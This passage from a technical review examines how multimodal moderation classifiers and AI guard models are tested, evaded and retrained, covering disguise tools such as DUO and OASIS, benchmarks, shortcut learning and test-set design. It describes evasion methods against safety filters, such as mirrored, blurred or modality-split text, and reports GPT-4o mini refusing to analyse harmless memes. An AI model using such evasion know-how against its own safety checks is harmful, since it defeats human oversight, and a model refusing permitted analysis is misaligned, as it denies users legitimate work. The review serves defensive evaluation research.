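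The average also overstates how well common disguises work. Across all 21 rules, the commercial services missed 53% of abusive images. Weighting each rule by how often it appeared among the 240 real images lowers the figure to about 41%, mainly because the services handled scribbles fairly well. Some rules also make the text hard for people to read. Wang and colleagues note that readers may have to flip a mirrored image to read it.

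### Small effects of position and sound

DUO's text is large and outlined, so it should be much easier to read than most of OASIS's. Wang and colleagues ran two small experiments with DUO that are relevant to reading, each with 20 seed sentences per kind of harm.

In one test, the picture and text in each video were moved from the left of the screen to the right. On average, 3.2% of the videos got past moderation after the move. The test used 60 sentences, so this is about two videos per service. The meaning had not changed, so these errors must come from how the services process the screen.

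The effect may be larger than it looks, because the services usually missed DUO's videos with pictures and text anyway, and the move could only help videos that a service had caught beforehand. If a service caught 25% of the videos on the left and the 3.2% is a share of all videos, the move let through about one in eight of the videos it had caught. The researchers don't say how many videos became easier to catch after the move, so some of the change could be ordinary variation near the threshold.

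The other experiment presented whole seed sentences in a single modality. The services caught 94.7% of the videos that showed the sentence as text, but only 84.2% of those that played it as speech. Amazon and Google didn't analyse sound, so an average over all five services could not have exceeded 60%, and the 84.2% must come from the three Chinese services. Those three services missed about one spoken sentence in six even though no sentence was split between modalities, so some of DUO's errors on videos with speech are probably failures to transcribe it.

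### When the classifier does not combine the parts

To study how text and image combine, a tester needs separate labels for the text, the image and the pair. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, provides all three for 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written messages. Each label is safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content mentions a harmful subject without encouraging harm, as a history lesson might.

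Three labels for each of three items give 27 possible patterns. Some never occur because, for example, adding a picture can't make clearly unsafe text safe. The researchers found 17 patterns in practice. The most relevant here is a safe image and safe text that are unsafe together, such as a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering how falling feels.

Palaskar and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for five of them published accuracy by pattern of safe and unsafe labels. These five models chose the right label about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% of the time when only the pair was unsafe.

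The second result rests on only about 40 pairs that follow this pattern, judging by the published figures on agreement between annotators. With 42 pairs, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 55% would run from about 40% to 69%. The whole interval is well below 90%, so the drop is real, but small differences between models on this pattern mean little.

The researchers also asked models to judge each image alone and each text alone. The table shows the models' accuracy, including a run in which the researchers prompted them to describe the image, summarise the text and consider the two together before answering.

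| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Pair | Pair, with step-by-step prompt |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 79.0% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2% | 80.6% | 65.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 67.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.2% | 60.3% | 49.4% | 52.1% |

All four models did worse on image-text pairs than on the image or the text alone. That result is only weak evidence that they have trouble combining the two, because a mistake about either part can carry over into the judgement of the pair. If GPT-4o's mistakes on images and text were independent, it would judge both parts correctly about 57% of the time (0.718 × 0.790), which is not far above its accuracy on pairs.

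The breakdown of errors is more useful. In 34% of the models' errors on pairs, they had labelled both the image and the text correctly. Some of these errors are still recognition failures, because a model can correctly label the rooftop photograph safe without noticing that it shows a rooftop, just as a service can correctly pass a photograph of cigarettes that it doesn't recognise. Palaskar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the fault in these cases can't lie in how a model processes the image. Some of the other 66% may also involve a failure to combine the image and text, as well as the mistake in labelling one of them.

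The step-by-step prompt helped GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model, which suggests that without it they detected relevant details but did not use them. It slightly reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the larger Qwen model.

Testers can also hold the meaning fixed by rewriting the image and text as a single sentence. Liu and colleagues did this for CSR-Bench and found that 12 of 13 models responded less safely to the image and text than to the rewritten sentence.

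### Tests that the text alone can solve

A high score can mislead in the opposite way. If the text beside each harmful picture already describes the harm, a classifier can pass the test without looking at the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. Let J be a judge that labels content safe or unsafe, T the text and I the image. An unsafe pair has this flaw if:

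J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

To see how common it is, the researchers ran four existing benchmarks through Llama Guard 3 Vision, once with the text and image together and once with the text alone.

| Benchmark | Pairs flagged | Pairs flagged both with and without the image |
|--|--|--|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV (original requests) | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91% | 30.00% |
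| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

Removing the image made almost no difference. But the judge flagged only 31% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the comparison shows nothing about the rest. A judge that mostly ignores images would also produce nearly identical results with and without the image. The researchers also ran the check with GPT-4o as the judge.

Hu and colleagues also trained a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, to refuse unsafe requests, using only text examples. On three existing benchmarks, it then responded safely at least about 96% of the time. They then built 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text doesn't reveal the harm in the picture. On these, the same model responded safely 14% of the time, while versions trained on image-text pairs did so between 21% and 35% of the time, a difference the older benchmarks did not show.

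When test writers remove the harm from the text, they can end up putting it in the image instead. Palaskar and colleagues classify VLSBench as a set of unsafe images with safe text, so an image classifier alone might solve much of it. Hu and colleagues ran two detectors on the images and neither flagged any, but both detectors look for sexual content and would not be expected to flag a gun or a syringe. To measure whether a classifier combines text and image, a tester has to run each input once without the text and once without the image.

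### Harmless pairs that a single part blocks

A system that reacts strongly to the image or the text alone can also block harmless posts. Palaskar and colleagues found that models often mislabelled safe and borderline pairs when either part was unsafe by itself, such as a disturbing historical photograph paired with an ordinary question about it. Such a system may still score well on a test made up entirely of harmful posts.

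Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, looked for this problem in GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that was then widely used. They gave it 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, each with its text typed out separately, and asked whether each was hateful. The model refused to analyse 144 of them, including a picture of a Pride parade and a popular meme format showing the actor Leonardo DiCaprio.

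For each refusal, the researchers sent the image again with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of the images again, and the researchers attributed these refusals to the image. It accepted the other 72, so they attributed the original refusals to the text. They concluded that separate filters for images and text block memes before the model can consider the two together.

The experiment can't justify dividing the cases this neatly. The researchers never submitted the text alone, so some of the 72 "text" cases could be reactions to the combination. The memes also have their captions printed on them, so an "image-only" submission still contained the words. The new request also no longer asked about hate, which might have made a refusal less likely. The diagnosis would be firmer if the researchers had tested the picture without its caption and the caption without the picture,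 using the same instruction throughout.

The study still gives good evidence that the model refused harmless memes, although its tables are inconsistent. One table is described as covering 343 memes, with refusals excluded, but its entries add up to 487, the total with refusals included. According to an appendix, the researchers counted every refusal as "hateful". If the table follows that rule, at most 113 of the 144 refused memes were hateful, so at least 31 were harmless.

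A moderation team needs to record such refusals in a separate column of the results. A refusal is not evidence that the model found the meme hateful, and counting it as a catch would lower the error-finding rate without showing that the model understood the meme.

### What can explain DUO's misses

DUO's published experiments include only some of the four submissions. Wang and colleagues sent the seed sentences as plain text and showed them as text in videos. They did not submit the pictures alone, and they did not report testing the image services with whole sentences on blank images.

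OASIS partly fills the second gap. One of its rules surrounds an image of the sentence with unrelated landscape photographs. Baidu's service missed 6% to 14% of these images, depending on the kind of harm, and Tencent's missed 0% to 6%. Both services could therefore read a sentence placed among photographs and apply the relevant moderation rules to it. Yet each missed more than three-quarters of DUO's images in every category tested. The comparison is closest for Baidu, because the two studies list the same version of its service. Failure to read the text or lack of a relevant rule can't explain most of Baidu's misses, and probably can't explain most of Tencent's.

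For Google and Alibaba, failure to read the text in the image remains a plausible cause. Google's service missed every sentence surrounded by photographs, and Alibaba's missed between 54% and 100% of them. These images are long and the sentence takes up only part of them, whereas DUO's captions are large, so the services may have read DUO's text better. No published test shows whether poor reading caused the misses. There is even less evidence for Amazon, which OASIS didn't cover.

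(OASIS is less help as a check on whether the services worked at all. Its authors report that five services caught 97.8% of 150 ordinary harmful images, exactly the figure in the DUO paper, although one set of services includes Microsoft and the other Amazon. One paper may have reused the other's result.)

A recognition failure is harder to rule out. DUO kept a picture only if Baidu's image recognition service named the right object, so at least one Baidu product recognised the pictures. Baidu's moderation service may use a different network, but a failure to combine text and image is the most likely explanation for its results. Nobody checked whether Google's, Amazon's, Tencent's or Alibaba's service recognised the pictures. Some of the pornographic posts contain pictures that may be explicit on their own. A service that missed one of those pictures would have failed at recognition, whatever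 the caption said.

The best evidence of a failure to combine modalities comes from some of DUO's videos that have no pictures. Part of a sentence is spoken and the rest appears as text, so there is nothing to recognise except words. Tencent's service missed all of these videos for both kinds of harm tested. It must have been able to process each modality separately, because if the averages for whole sentences give each service equal weight, it caught at least 73% of those shown as text and at least 52% of those spoken.

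Baidu's results on the same kind of video, where both halves were words, were quite different. Its service missed 33% of the hateful videos and 11% of the pornographic ones, compared with 72% and 51% when the videos combined a picture with text. This could be because the service joined the transcript and the screen text before classifying them, or just because the insult was always in a form that a list of banned words could catch.

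The two research models, ResNet and Vision Transformer, classify whole images and have no OCR or text classifier, so they probably couldn't read the captions. Their high error-finding rates reflect that design and are weak evidence about systems that process both text and images. Wang and colleagues retrained only these two models on DUO's posts.

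## Retraining on the missed inputs

A missed test post is also a labelled training example, since its label comes with the seed sentence. Engineers can add the misses to a classifier's training data and train it again, a step called robust retraining. When Wang and colleagues did this with ResNet and Vision Transformer, DUO's error-finding rates fell from between 75% and 94% to below 6%. The experiment doesn't show whether the classifiers learned to recognise harmful posts or only posts made by DUO.

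### DUO's experiment

The researchers had trained two models, each once on hateful memes and once on advertisements, which gave them four classifiers to repair. For each classifier, they randomly picked 100 of the DUO posts it had missed, labelled them harmful and added them to its original training set. They retrained it with the same settings, so that only the data differed, and tested it with DUO again.

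| Model | Kind of harm | EFR before | EFR after |
|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet | Hate and abuse | 94.1% | 5.7% |
| Vision Transformer | Hate and abuse | 90.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet | Malicious advertising | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Vision Transformer | Malicious advertising | 75.3% | 2.5% |

They also ran the retrained classifiers on the original test sets and report, without giving figures, that accuracy stayed the same in all four cases.

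The new examples were a small share of the training data. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that the Hateful Memes training set has 8,500 memes, 36% of them hateful. Adding 100 hateful memes to the existing 3,060 or so increased their number by only 3%. In the advertising data, the new posts made up roughly one image in 800. The original training ran through the data 15 times, so with the same settings each new post also went through the network 15 times.

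Wang and colleagues write only that they used DUO to test the retrained models, so it is unclear how much the test posts differed from the training posts. None of the four rates after retraining matches a whole number of posts out of 85, the likely size of the first test, or out of 425, which would be five posts from each of 85 seeds, so the researchers probably generated a new batch.

Even a new batch would have had a lot in common with the training posts. If ResNet missed 400 of 425 posts and the researchers drew 100 of those misses at random, the 100 would include at least one post from about three-quarters of the seed sentences. The pictures would also repeat. DUO uses at most 20 keywords for each kind of harm in each language, and five search results per keyword, so it has no more than 100 pictures to choose from in each case. Every post would follow the same sentence template and have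 the same style of lettering.

### OASIS and MTTM

Wang and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with OASIS, their tool for disguised text in images. They retrained a system made up of the OCR program Tesseract and a text classifier trained on tweets. They collected 1,000 images that the system had missed and retrained Tesseract on them, paired with the correct words. Then they added the words to the text classifier's training data with the label "harmful".

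Across 20 kinds of disguise, the system had missed between 44% and 100% of the images. After retraining it missed between 4% and 36%, and the average fell from 84% to 14%. Mirrored text remained the hardest at 36%, followed by sentences hidden among harmless words (28%) and blurred images (24%). (The 20 rates from before retraining match, figure for figure, those of the research model in OASIS's main test, although the paper describes the retrained text classifier as a different model. The researchers may have reused the earlier results.)

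Because the researchers changed the OCR and the text classifier at the same time, their results don't show how much each contributed. Most of the gain probably came from better OCR. OASIS uses only sentences that the system already flags when they appear as plain text, so adding them to the text classifier's training data should have taught it little.

Retraining the OCR program is also less likely to go wrong than retraining a classifier on harmful posts alone. DUO labeled every new post "harmful" when retraining its classifiers. An OCR program is instead trained to output the wording of an image, so if Tesseract learns to read rotated letters, it should read them in a harmless sentence too, and the text classifier can then pass that sentence.

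*MTTM* (2023) describes the same group's earlier tool for disguised text without images. Retraining with 300 missed sentences cut the error-finding rates from between 12% and 81.4% to between 0% and 5.9%. Accuracy on the original test set fell from 91.5% to 91.2%, a difference of about 15 tweets out of about 4,960. *MTTM* is the only one of the three papers with accuracy figures.

None of these experiments included a commercial service, because retraining requires access to the model. In the OASIS paper, Wang and colleagues expect commercial services would improve too, since the underlying models are similar. That is reasonable for OASIS, whose research system reads text and then classifies it, as many services do. It is less reasonable for DUO, because Baidu's service can read captions and the two research models probably couldn't, so the same training posts could affect them quite differently.

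### What the results support

DUO's experiment shows that the weakness took little effort to remove, at least for posts of this kind. Retraining on 100 automatically labelled images cut the error-finding rate by more than nine-tenths for both models and both kinds of harm. These drops are far too large to be due to chance.

Retraining also doesn't seem to have hurt performance on the original task. This matters because a classifier that flags every image has an error-finding rate of 0%, and checking its accuracy on the original task can expose the problem. An operator might value the result even if the classifiers learned nothing general. For example, if a spammer floods a platform with thousands of posts in one fixed format, a classifier that learns the format from the first 100 will stop the rest.

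But unchanged accuracy is less reassuring here than usual. Image-only models do barely better than guessing on Hateful Memes, so the abuse classifiers had little accuracy to lose. About 83% of the images in the advertising data are advertisements, so a classifier that flagged everything would score about 83% on a test set with the same mix. To rule this out, a reader needs the accuracy before and after retraining, and preferably the false alarm rate.

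### A classifier that learns only the lettering

A shortcut is a surface feature, such as a font, that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. DUO's lettering could easily become a shortcut, because all 100 added posts have the same large, outlined letters and the label "harmful". If the original memes have different lettering, a network can classify every added post correctly from its lettering alone.

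Let f be the classifier before retraining, and suppose that retraining turns it into g:

g(x) = harmful, if x has DUO's lettering

g(x) = f(x), otherwise

This classifier catches every DUO post, so its error-finding rate is 0%. Its accuracy on the original test set can change only if some of those images happen to have DUO's lettering. But g also flags every harmless post in that style, such as a photograph of group X captioned "are welcome" or a picture of a lost cat with "Tel: 555 0100" underneath.

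The table compares g with a classifier that learned what the posts mean. The figures are invented, with a starting point close to ResNet's.

| Test | Before retraining | Learned the meaning | Learned the lettering |
|--|--|--|--|
| 100 harmful posts in DUO's lettering | Misses 94 | Misses 5 | Misses 0 |
| 1,000 memes in other lettering | 530 correct | 530 correct | 530 correct |
| 100 harmless posts in DUO's lettering | Flags 6 | Flags 5 | Flags 100 |

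DUO's experiment included only the first two tests. On those, the classifier that learned the lettering looks slightly better than the one that learned the meaning. But on the first and third tests together, the classifier that learned the lettering gets half of the 200 posts right, the same as guessing.

Like the lettering, the source of the images could act as a shortcut. The pictures in Hateful Memes are licensed stock photographs, while DUO's come from a web search. A network might learn to separate the added posts from the original ones by differences in image size or compression.

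Image networks do learn associations of this kind. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) studied 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Some of the photographs have Chinese watermarks. The researchers pasted seven random characters onto 998 ordinary pictures and compared each network's outputs with and without them. Chinese characters affected the scores for classes unrelated to writing, such as "broom", "apron" and "monitor". In one network, GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them.

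The 20 networks included several ResNets and a Vision Transformer, the two families that DUO's researchers retrained. Latin letters had a weaker effect, mostly on classes whose images normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Even so, networks like these have features that respond to printed text before anyone trains them on memes, so retraining would only have to link those features to the label "harmful".

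Researchers have also planted shortcuts deliberately. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) describes stamping a handwritten digit on each training image to indicate its class, so that a network can score well without learning what the image shows. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) is closer to DUO's pair of results. Its method trains a network to give chosen answers on a special set of images, so that the owner can later prove who made it. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 100% on the special set, while an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0%, and both had roughly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. A near-perfect score on added images and unchanged accuracy elsewhere can therefore come from memorisation alone. The parallel is closest if DUO's retest repeated some of the training posts.

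DUO's two classifiers more likely used a shortcut than the meaning of the posts, but this evidence doesn't prove it. The training data fit both explanations, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that it is generally impossible to identify which features are shortcuts without further information. To use the meaning, a network without OCR would have had to learn from 100 images to read the captions and connect them with the pictures, with no harmless DUO posts to show that the words made any difference.

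### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Language researchers had faced a similar problem a few years earlier. Models failed on challenge sets, which are collections of test examples designed to expose a particular weakness, but it was often unclear whether a model was incapable of the task or had just not been trained on such examples. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed a way to find out. The tester trains the model further on a few challenge examples, then measures it on new challenge examples and on the original test set.

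They describe three outcomes:

1. The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model had no trouble learning from them.
2. Neither score changes. The model probably has a weakness that a few examples can't fix.
3. The score on the original test falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two sets conflict in some way, for instance because they have different proportions of each label.

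Liu and colleagues tried the method on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One challenge set added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence, which confused the models without changing the answer. After extra training on 100 such examples, less than 0.03% of the number in the original training set, one model closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the original test and the challenge set. Its score on the original test stayed high, which made this the first outcome. Misspelled sentences led to the second outcome, as extra training made little difference even for a version of the model that processed individual characters.

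The third outcome appeared on a set meant to test reasoning about numbers. The same model closed the whole gap with 100 examples, but its score on the original test fell substantially. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model had learned arithmetic from so few examples, so they looked for patterns in the data and found that three simple rules gave the right answer over 80% of the time. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the correct answer for 95% of those was "neutral", a pattern a model could learn without comparing any numbers.

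DUO's results look like the first outcome, which would mean that Hateful Memes contained nothing like DUO's posts and 100 examples filled the gap. The error-finding rate did not stay near 90% after retraining, so the models can clearly tell DUO's posts from harmless memes. But they may do it by using a pattern that the tool itself put into the data, as the language model did to pass the number test.

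Liu and colleagues also warn that their method shows little when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, because a model can learn to give that answer every time. One of the sets they discuss, on words with opposite meanings, has this problem, and so do DUO's posts. A model that always gives the same answer would normally be easy to spot because it does badly on the original test.

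DUO's design makes that less likely. Liu and colleagues continued training on the challenge examples alone, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed 100 posts into thousands of original images. The original images train the network to keep classifying ordinary memes as it did before, while the new posts train it to label posts in DUO's style "harmful". A network that learns both will show no loss of accuracy, so the first outcome is weaker evidence here than it was for Liu and colleagues.

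Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested whether the first outcome can be trusted even when the labels are balanced. They built new sets from sentence templates and trained BERT, a language model, on them. One set again concerned numbers, such as "the deal took more than 7 weeks", which implies "the deal took more than 2 weeks". When training and test examples came from different templates, BERT learned the task after about 10,000 examples and scored almost perfectly with 100,000.

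The researchers then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but its accuracy stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 training examples. They concluded that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers.

Their second set covered rewordings such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT did well on verbs that weren't in its training examples, but after training on simple sentences it did worse on complex ones. The kind of change that exposes a problem therefore depends on the task, so a tester can't rely on a single kind of new example.

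### How to split generated posts

For a retraining experiment with DUO, the tester should divide the material, including the sentences and pictures, into training and test sets before generating any posts. Dividing the finished posts at random will put posts with the same sentence or picture in both sets.

| What differs in the test posts | Explanation for a low EFR that it rules out |
|--|--|
| Seed sentences, including their keywords | The classifier memorised particular sentences or words |
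| Sentence template | It reacts to fixed wording, such as "are" before an insult |
| Image source | It memorised particular pictures, or recognises traces of where they came from |
| Lettering | It reacts to the font, outline, size or position of the text |

All the posts made from one seed sentence should go in the same set, either training or test. That isn't enough for DUO, because different seeds share keywords. Suppose DUO's 20 keywords for one kind of harm are 10 groups and 10 insults, which make 100 pairs. If the tester reserves three groups and three insults for testing, 49 pairs contain only training words and nine contain only test words. The other 42 combine a training word with a test word, so they shouldn't go in either main set, but they can form a separate test.

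Nine seeds are too few for a precise result, so the tester needs more keywords. With 40 groups and 40 insults, reserving 12 of each would give 144 test pairs and leave 784 for training.

**Templates.** DUO has only one template for each kind of harm, so a tester would have to write others. Training posts could use "A is/are B", and test posts could use a threat or a demand to exclude group X. Some test posts should be longer or more complicated than any training sentence, because BERT had trouble with reworded sentences of that kind. Rozen and colleagues used 28 templates for one set and 30 for the other.

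The same picture of a group can appear under ten different insults, so a test set with new captions may still contain pictures from the training set. The tester should put each picture in only one of the two sets and check for resized or cropped copies in the other. Some test pictures should also come from a different kind of source than the training pictures, such as users' own photographs instead of search results.

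The source of the memes can matter a lot. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared the Hateful Memes dataset with memes from Pinterest and found that the Pinterest memes were more varied. They included screenshots of conversations and text on a plain background. A classifier trained on captioned photographs may have had no training examples of either kind.

The lettering in the training posts should vary in font, outline, size and position, and the tester should keep some combinations for testing only. If all the training posts have large outlined letters, the test could include small plain captions or text in a band above the picture. *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcuts in image and text models, notes that both the style and the location of a watermark affect how much a model relies on it, so a test that changes the font but leaves the text in the same corner would be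 incomplete.

The tester can then build six test sets. The first uses familiar keywords, templates, image sources and lettering in new posts. Four others each change a different one of these features, and the last changes all of them. The tester should run the classifier on the same six sets before and after retraining. If the error rate after retraining is about 5% on the first set and below 10% with new keywords, templates or image sources, but 70% with new lettering, the classifier has probably learned to react to the familiar lettering.

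Varying the lettering in the training posts might fix that, but the tester should then rerun all six tests. *Peel, Don't Whack* discusses evidence that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. A classifier that can no longer use the outline might start using the image source.

The results for each set and template should also appear separately, because an average can hide the ones that didn't improve. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, accuracy rose by more than 25 percentage points on 13 kinds of task after retraining, but it fell on another. It stayed at 14.3% on one more, though that figure came from only seven test cases.

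A control experiment would test the shortcut explanation more directly. The tester retrains a second copy of the classifier on 100 harmless posts in DUO's lettering, such as a teapot captioned "are Tuesday", all deliberately labelled harmful. This copy can't learn anything about insults from these posts. If its error-finding rate on real DUO posts falls as much as the first copy's did, the meaning of the training posts probably contributed little to the improvement.

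Even a careful split won't reveal some shortcuts if all the test posts are harmful. A classifier that flags any picture with a large caption would catch harmful posts with new keywords, pictures or fonts, and its miss rate could be close to 0% on most of the six sets. To detect this shortcut, each set also needs harmless posts with the same kinds of picture and lettering.

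## Retraining with harmless examples and testing on outside data

Since DUO, researchers retraining moderation models have usually added harmless examples along with the harmful ones, so a model can't do well by flagging everything. But the harmless examples also have to resemble the harmful ones. If every harmful post has a generated picture and every harmless post has a photograph, a model can get all the labels right by detecting generated pictures, regardless of what the posts mean.

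An outside test, which uses data from a source absent from training, can expose this kind of shortcut because a feature that predicts the label in one collection of posts often fails to predict it in another.

### Balanced examples with written reasoning

Cui and colleagues trained a guard model, ShieldVLM, starting from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open vision-language model. They used 4,238 examples, exactly half of them harmful. The harmful examples came from MMIT, their dataset of text-image pairs in which the text and image are each harmless alone. The training data covered statements, questions to an AI system, and questions with the system's answers.

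Each example included a label and an explanation. GPT-4o received the text-image pair with its correct label and wrote the explanation in three steps. It described what the text and the image each convey, considered what could follow from the two together, and then judged whether the combination posed a specific risk. People reviewed the explanations and added notes where GPT-4o had misunderstood the example. ShieldVLM learned to write an explanation before giving its verdict.

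The table shows accuracy on statements, the part of the test closest to social media posts. "Implicit harm" means harm that appears only when the text and picture are combined.

| System | Implicit harm | Outside data |
|--|--|--|
| OpenAI moderation | 50.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before training | 55.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 91.8% |
| ShieldVLM | 89.1% | 94.3% |

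The implicit-harm test has 210 harmful statements and 210 harmless ones. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the model caught 47 of the harmful statements before training and 170 afterwards, so the share it missed fell from 78% to 19%. Its false alarms fell from 23 to 6. OpenAI's service had an accuracy of about 50% because it labeled nearly every statement harmless.

The outside statements come from two social media datasets, Hateful Memes and Twitter17, and the harm in them is explicit. There are 423 harmful posts and 200 harmless ones, so a model that called everything harmful would score 67.9%. The untrained model's 77.1% is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its F1 on harmless posts was only 0.32, which suggests that it flagged most of them. Training raised that figure to 0.91, while F1 on harmful posts rose from 0.86 to 0.96. On outside data, then, ShieldVLM improved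 mainly by raising fewer false alarms. (The exact error rates are uncertain. The untrained model's scores would require it to catch about 447 harmful posts, more than the test contains.)

### What the explanations contributed

Cui and colleagues tested whether the explanations mattered by training one version of ShieldVLM to give only a label and another to give the label before the explanation. The table shows average accuracy over statements, questions and answered questions.

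| Version | Implicit harm | Outside data |
|--|--|--|
| Before training | 57.5% | 72.4% |
| Label only | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Label, then explanation | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| Explanation, then label | 85.0% | 89.2% |

Training on labels alone produced almost all of the improvement on implicit harm but only about two-thirds of the improvement on outside data. Cui and colleagues suggest that the label-only version learned superficial patterns in the training data, which helped more on test posts from the same source than on posts from elsewhere.

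The results for untrained models support this. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without giving an explanation, their accuracy on implicit harm fell by about 3 and 4 points. Reasoning evidently helps with the task, so a trained model that barely needs it may have learned a shortcut. Training could also have taught ShieldVLM to connect text and image without writing out the connection, but that alone wouldn't explain the drop on outside data.

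The order matters because a model that gives its label first can't use the explanation to choose the label. The label-first model learned from the same explanations and still did worst on outside data. The differences are modest, though, and another training run might change them somewhat.

### Photographs and generated pictures

ShieldVLM's training data contains an obvious possible shortcut. The harmless statements come from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, while all but 33 of MMIT's 1,050 harmful statements have pictures made by an image generator. A rule that labelled generated pictures harmful and photographs harmless would be correct for about 98% of these statements. The wording could be a second shortcut, because MS-COCO captions describe the picture, while MMIT statements usually express an opinion or an intention.

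ShieldVLM can't have relied only on whether a picture was generated or photographed. It missed 40 of the 210 harmful test statements, many more than a good detector of generated pictures would miss. The outside test is stronger evidence, because ShieldVLM caught most of the harmful posts in Hateful Memes and Twitter17. Both datasets are older than the generator used for MMIT, so a model that passed every photograph as harmless would have missed nearly all of those posts.

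But the shortcut could still account for part of the improvement on MMIT, and the outside posts may contain a different one. If most of the harmful posts are memes and most of the harmless ones are ordinary tweets, a classifier could separate them by checking for a caption printed on the picture. The harm in the outside posts is also explicit, so testing on them doesn't show whether ShieldVLM can recognise implicit harm in pairs that another team built.

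A tester could easily check for the picture shortcut by generating new pictures from the MS-COCO captions with the same image generator. The posts would stay harmless, so a jump in false alarms would mean that the model was reacting to generated pictures. For training, the better remedy is to make true harmless counterparts. The sentence about choosing flowers for a wedding could appear once with generated chrysanthemums and once with generated roses, so that the flower is the only useful clue.

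### When training changes how readily a model flags

MiShield, the model for detecting sets of pictures that are harmful only together, also learned from balanced data with explanations. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* describes training it on 2,294 sets, half of them harmful. To produce the explanations, a more capable model listed three to five people, objects or actions in each picture, identified connections between the pictures and drew a conclusion. The researchers condensed this analysis to three sentences, removing irrelevant details and weak connections.

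The researchers trained several base models on the same data. The table shows results for two of them on the test sets of 287 harmful and 287 harmless examples, with counts calculated from the published scores. The version based on Qwen3-VL 8B is the main MiShield model.

| Base model | Harmful sets caught, before | After | Harmless sets flagged, before | After |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 129 (45.0%) | 264 (92.0%) | 11 (3.8%) | 28 (9.8%) |
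| InternVL3 8B | 232 (80.8%) | 232 (80.8%) | 65 (22.6%) | 26 (9.1%) |

The same training data affected the two models differently. Qwen's recall doubled and its false alarms more than doubled, while InternVL3 caught exactly as many harmful sets as before and raised far fewer false alarms. Before training, Qwen rarely flagged anything and InternVL3 flagged sets often. Training brought them to similar false alarm rates.

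Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from a greater overall tendency to flag, which an operator could get without training by lowering the threshold. A fair comparison would lower the untrained model's threshold until it also flagged 9.8% of the harmless sets, then count how many harmful ones it caught. MiShield would probably still catch many more, but the difference would better measure what it learned.

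If 1% of posts were harmful, as in the earlier example, the extra false alarms would lower the share of flags that are correct from 10.6% to 8.7%, even though MiShield catches twice as many harmful posts as the untrained model.

Some of MiShield's mistakes look like side effects of learning to search for connections. One harmless set showed a meat market and some anatomical models, and MiShield inferred a trade in human remains. In another, it mistook a textured green object packed in straw for a landmine. Training on more harmless sets with suspicious-looking details might reduce such errors.

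*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* also includes outside tests on single pictures. MiShield scored 77.9% on the UnsafeBench dataset and 83.3% on the LlavaGuard dataset, close to or better than much larger models. The researchers conclude that training did not substantially reduce its ability to judge single pictures. But they left the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B out of this comparison, so there is no baseline for telling whether training lowered or raised the scores.

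Another test does include the untrained model, and uses sets of pictures from harm categories that the researchers reserved for evaluation. Accuracy rose from 63.5% before training to 86.7% after. The gain is large either way, but its size is uncertain because the untrained model's results are identical to another model's, and the untrained model's F1 scores imply an accuracy of about 68%. The pictures come from the same dataset as the training examples, so the test covers new harm categories but not a new data source.

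(The evidence on MiShield's explanations is weaker than ShieldVLM's. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* reports that removing any one sentence lowers accuracy, and names a 4-billion-parameter model as the one used. But the accuracy given for the full explanation, 91.1%, belongs to the 8-billion-parameter model. With full explanations the smaller model scored 87.6%, below all the shortened versions.)

### Memes that differ only in their target

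A more controlled way to test a retrained model is to vary one feature of a post at a time. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,000 memes, making ten versions of each of 500 base memes and changing only the community it refers to, such as women, immigrants or disabled people. If a model catches a joke about one group and misses the same joke about another, the change of group must have caused the difference.

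The memes cover 25 mechanisms, which the researchers call functionalities. Some express hatred through methods such as disguised spelling, visual metaphor, sarcasm and false compliments. Others are harmless contrasts, including counterspeech, which mentions or quotes hatred to oppose it. Two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84. About two-thirds of the memes are hateful.

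Because the labels are uneven, Bhaskar and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

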